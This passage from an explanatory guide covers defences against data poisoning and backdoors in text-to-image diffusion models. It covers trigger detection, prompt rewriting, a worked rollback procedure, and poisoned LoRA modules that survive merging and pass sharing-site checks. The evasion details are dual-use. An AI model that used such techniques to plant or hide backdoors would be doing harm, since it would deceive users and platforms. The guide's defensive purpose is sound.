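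Until a repair is ready, the owner can block or rewrite suspicious prompts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, train a small network on ordinary prompts to predict how attention, latents and predicted noise change from one step to the next. A prompt is suspicious if the actual changes differ too much from the prediction. To find the trigger, the method replaces each word with one that carries little meaning and checks whether the difference shrinks. Li and colleagues also tested the method on two diffusion transformers. The method does not change the model's weights. It would have a poor baseline in an imploded model, where ordinary prompts fail too.

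*PEPPER* (2025) rewrites prompts, based on the finding that backdoors survive simple synonyms but weaken in long, detailed prompts. Rewriting prompts is unlikely to help against Nightshade, which still succeeded 89% to 91% of the time when Shan and colleagues added settings, viewpoints, art styles or colours to prompts for a poisoned concept.

### Add-on modules

Many users customise a model with LoRA modules, small files they download from sharing sites. A module adds a correction to a weight matrix W:

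W_new = W + α · B · A

The module's file contains the small matrices A and B, and the user sets its strength α. The base weights don't change, so removing the module undoes all of its effects.

This is no longer easy when people merge modules and share the result. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built modules with a hidden function, such as adding a Nike logo to pictures of sportswear. They merged poisoned modules with harmless ones up to five times in a row, and the attack still worked in every test picture. Their modules also passed checks at two large sharing sites, Civitai and Liblib, which inspect images and look for copies but do not examine the weights for hidden functions.

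PEFTGuard, which detects poisoned modules from their weights, did better. Chen and colleagues trained it on 200 harmless and 200 poisoned modules, then tested it on 100 others, half of them poisoned. Its accuracy varied with the attention weights it used, from 76% to 84% on attack targets it had seen in training and from 62% to 78% on unseen targets. A version that used only the query weights did no better than chance.

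All the other versions caught every poisoned module, so their errors were false alarms. At 78% accuracy, the detector wrongly flagged 22 of the 50 harmless modules. If one upload in 100 were poisoned, then among 1,000 uploads it would flag the 10 poisoned ones and about 436 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. It could still help in choosing which modules to examine more closely.

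Examining modules more closely takes a lot of computing time. Chen and colleagues also searched for triggers by evolving short prompts to find ones that made a module's pictures unusually uniform and unlike the base model's. After more than 24 hours on one graphics card, the search had not found the exact trigger, but one of its prompts produced text that resembled the hidden web address. Making such a module took 17 to 25 minutes. Civitai trains about 868,000 modules a month, so searching each one for 24 hours would keep about 29,000 cards running continuously.

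Few other defences are available. Chen and colleagues consider several, including Elijah, TERD, Diff-Cleanse and T2IShield, applicable only to diffusion models that work on pixels. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also found the first three poorly suited to triggers in text. T2IShield seems to be listed by mistake, since Wang and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion, which doesn't work directly on pixels. But it was right only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

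Because so few checks are available, it is safer to get modules from a known source and to keep each one in a separate file so that it can be removed.

### A release procedure

Because reverting is the most dependable repair, an owner should prepare for it before each update:

1. Save the current weights with a date and a full list of the images and captions in the update. Without the list, the owner cannot repeat the update minus the poison.
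2. Keep a fixed set of test prompts and seeds. It should include groups of near concepts, such as "dog", "puppy" and "wolf", for the subjects that users request most, and several hundred far concepts.
3. Train a clean control from the same checkpoint, using images from a trusted source, and compare the update with it.
4. Compare the update with a much older checkpoint too. If the latest checkpoint is already poisoned, the control inherits the damage and the comparison will miss it. Small losses also add up, and a drop of 0.01 in each of 12 monthly updates comes to 0.12 in a year.
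5. Before seeing any scores, decide how large a drop will trigger a rollback.

The limit in step 5 should depend on how much clean training runs differ and on how many groups the owner tests. The numbers in this example are invented. A company adds 100,000 images to its model every month and tests 500 far concepts and 40 groups of near concepts. Among clean runs, the excess drop (the control's accuracy minus the update's) has a standard deviation of 0.01 for the far concepts and 0.04 for a group of near concepts.

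A limit of 0.08 per group would be too strict. If the differences follow a normal distribution, each group has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it by luck, so about one of the 40 groups would do so in every update. The company chooses 0.16, which a clean update would exceed about once in 800 months, and sets a limit of 0.03 for the far concepts. These are the results for June:

| Test concepts | Clean control | June update | Excess drop | Limit |
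|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog group | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Worst of the other groups | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Far concepts | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The dog group exceeds its limit, so the company goes back to the May version, which had also passed the comparison with an older checkpoint. A second test with new seeds gives an excess drop of 0.25, which rules out an unlucky set of pictures as the cause.

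The company still wants to keep what the model learned in June. Training the damaged version on 200,000 clean images would take twice as much computation as the June update, and Shan and colleagues' results suggest it probably wouldn't work. Erasing "dog" would leave users unable to generate dogs. Repeating the June update from the May checkpoint would take less computation than the clean training, but the company would first have to remove the poisoned data from the June training set.

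Because the company's filters cannot reliably tell which dog pictures are poisoned, it drops all 900 pairs with captions about dogs or closely related animals and trains on the other 99,100. The model learns nothing new about dogs that month, but the dog group now scores 0.87, 0.01 below the control, so the company releases the new version. If the group had failed again, the company would have kept the May version in service and looked for poison under other captions.
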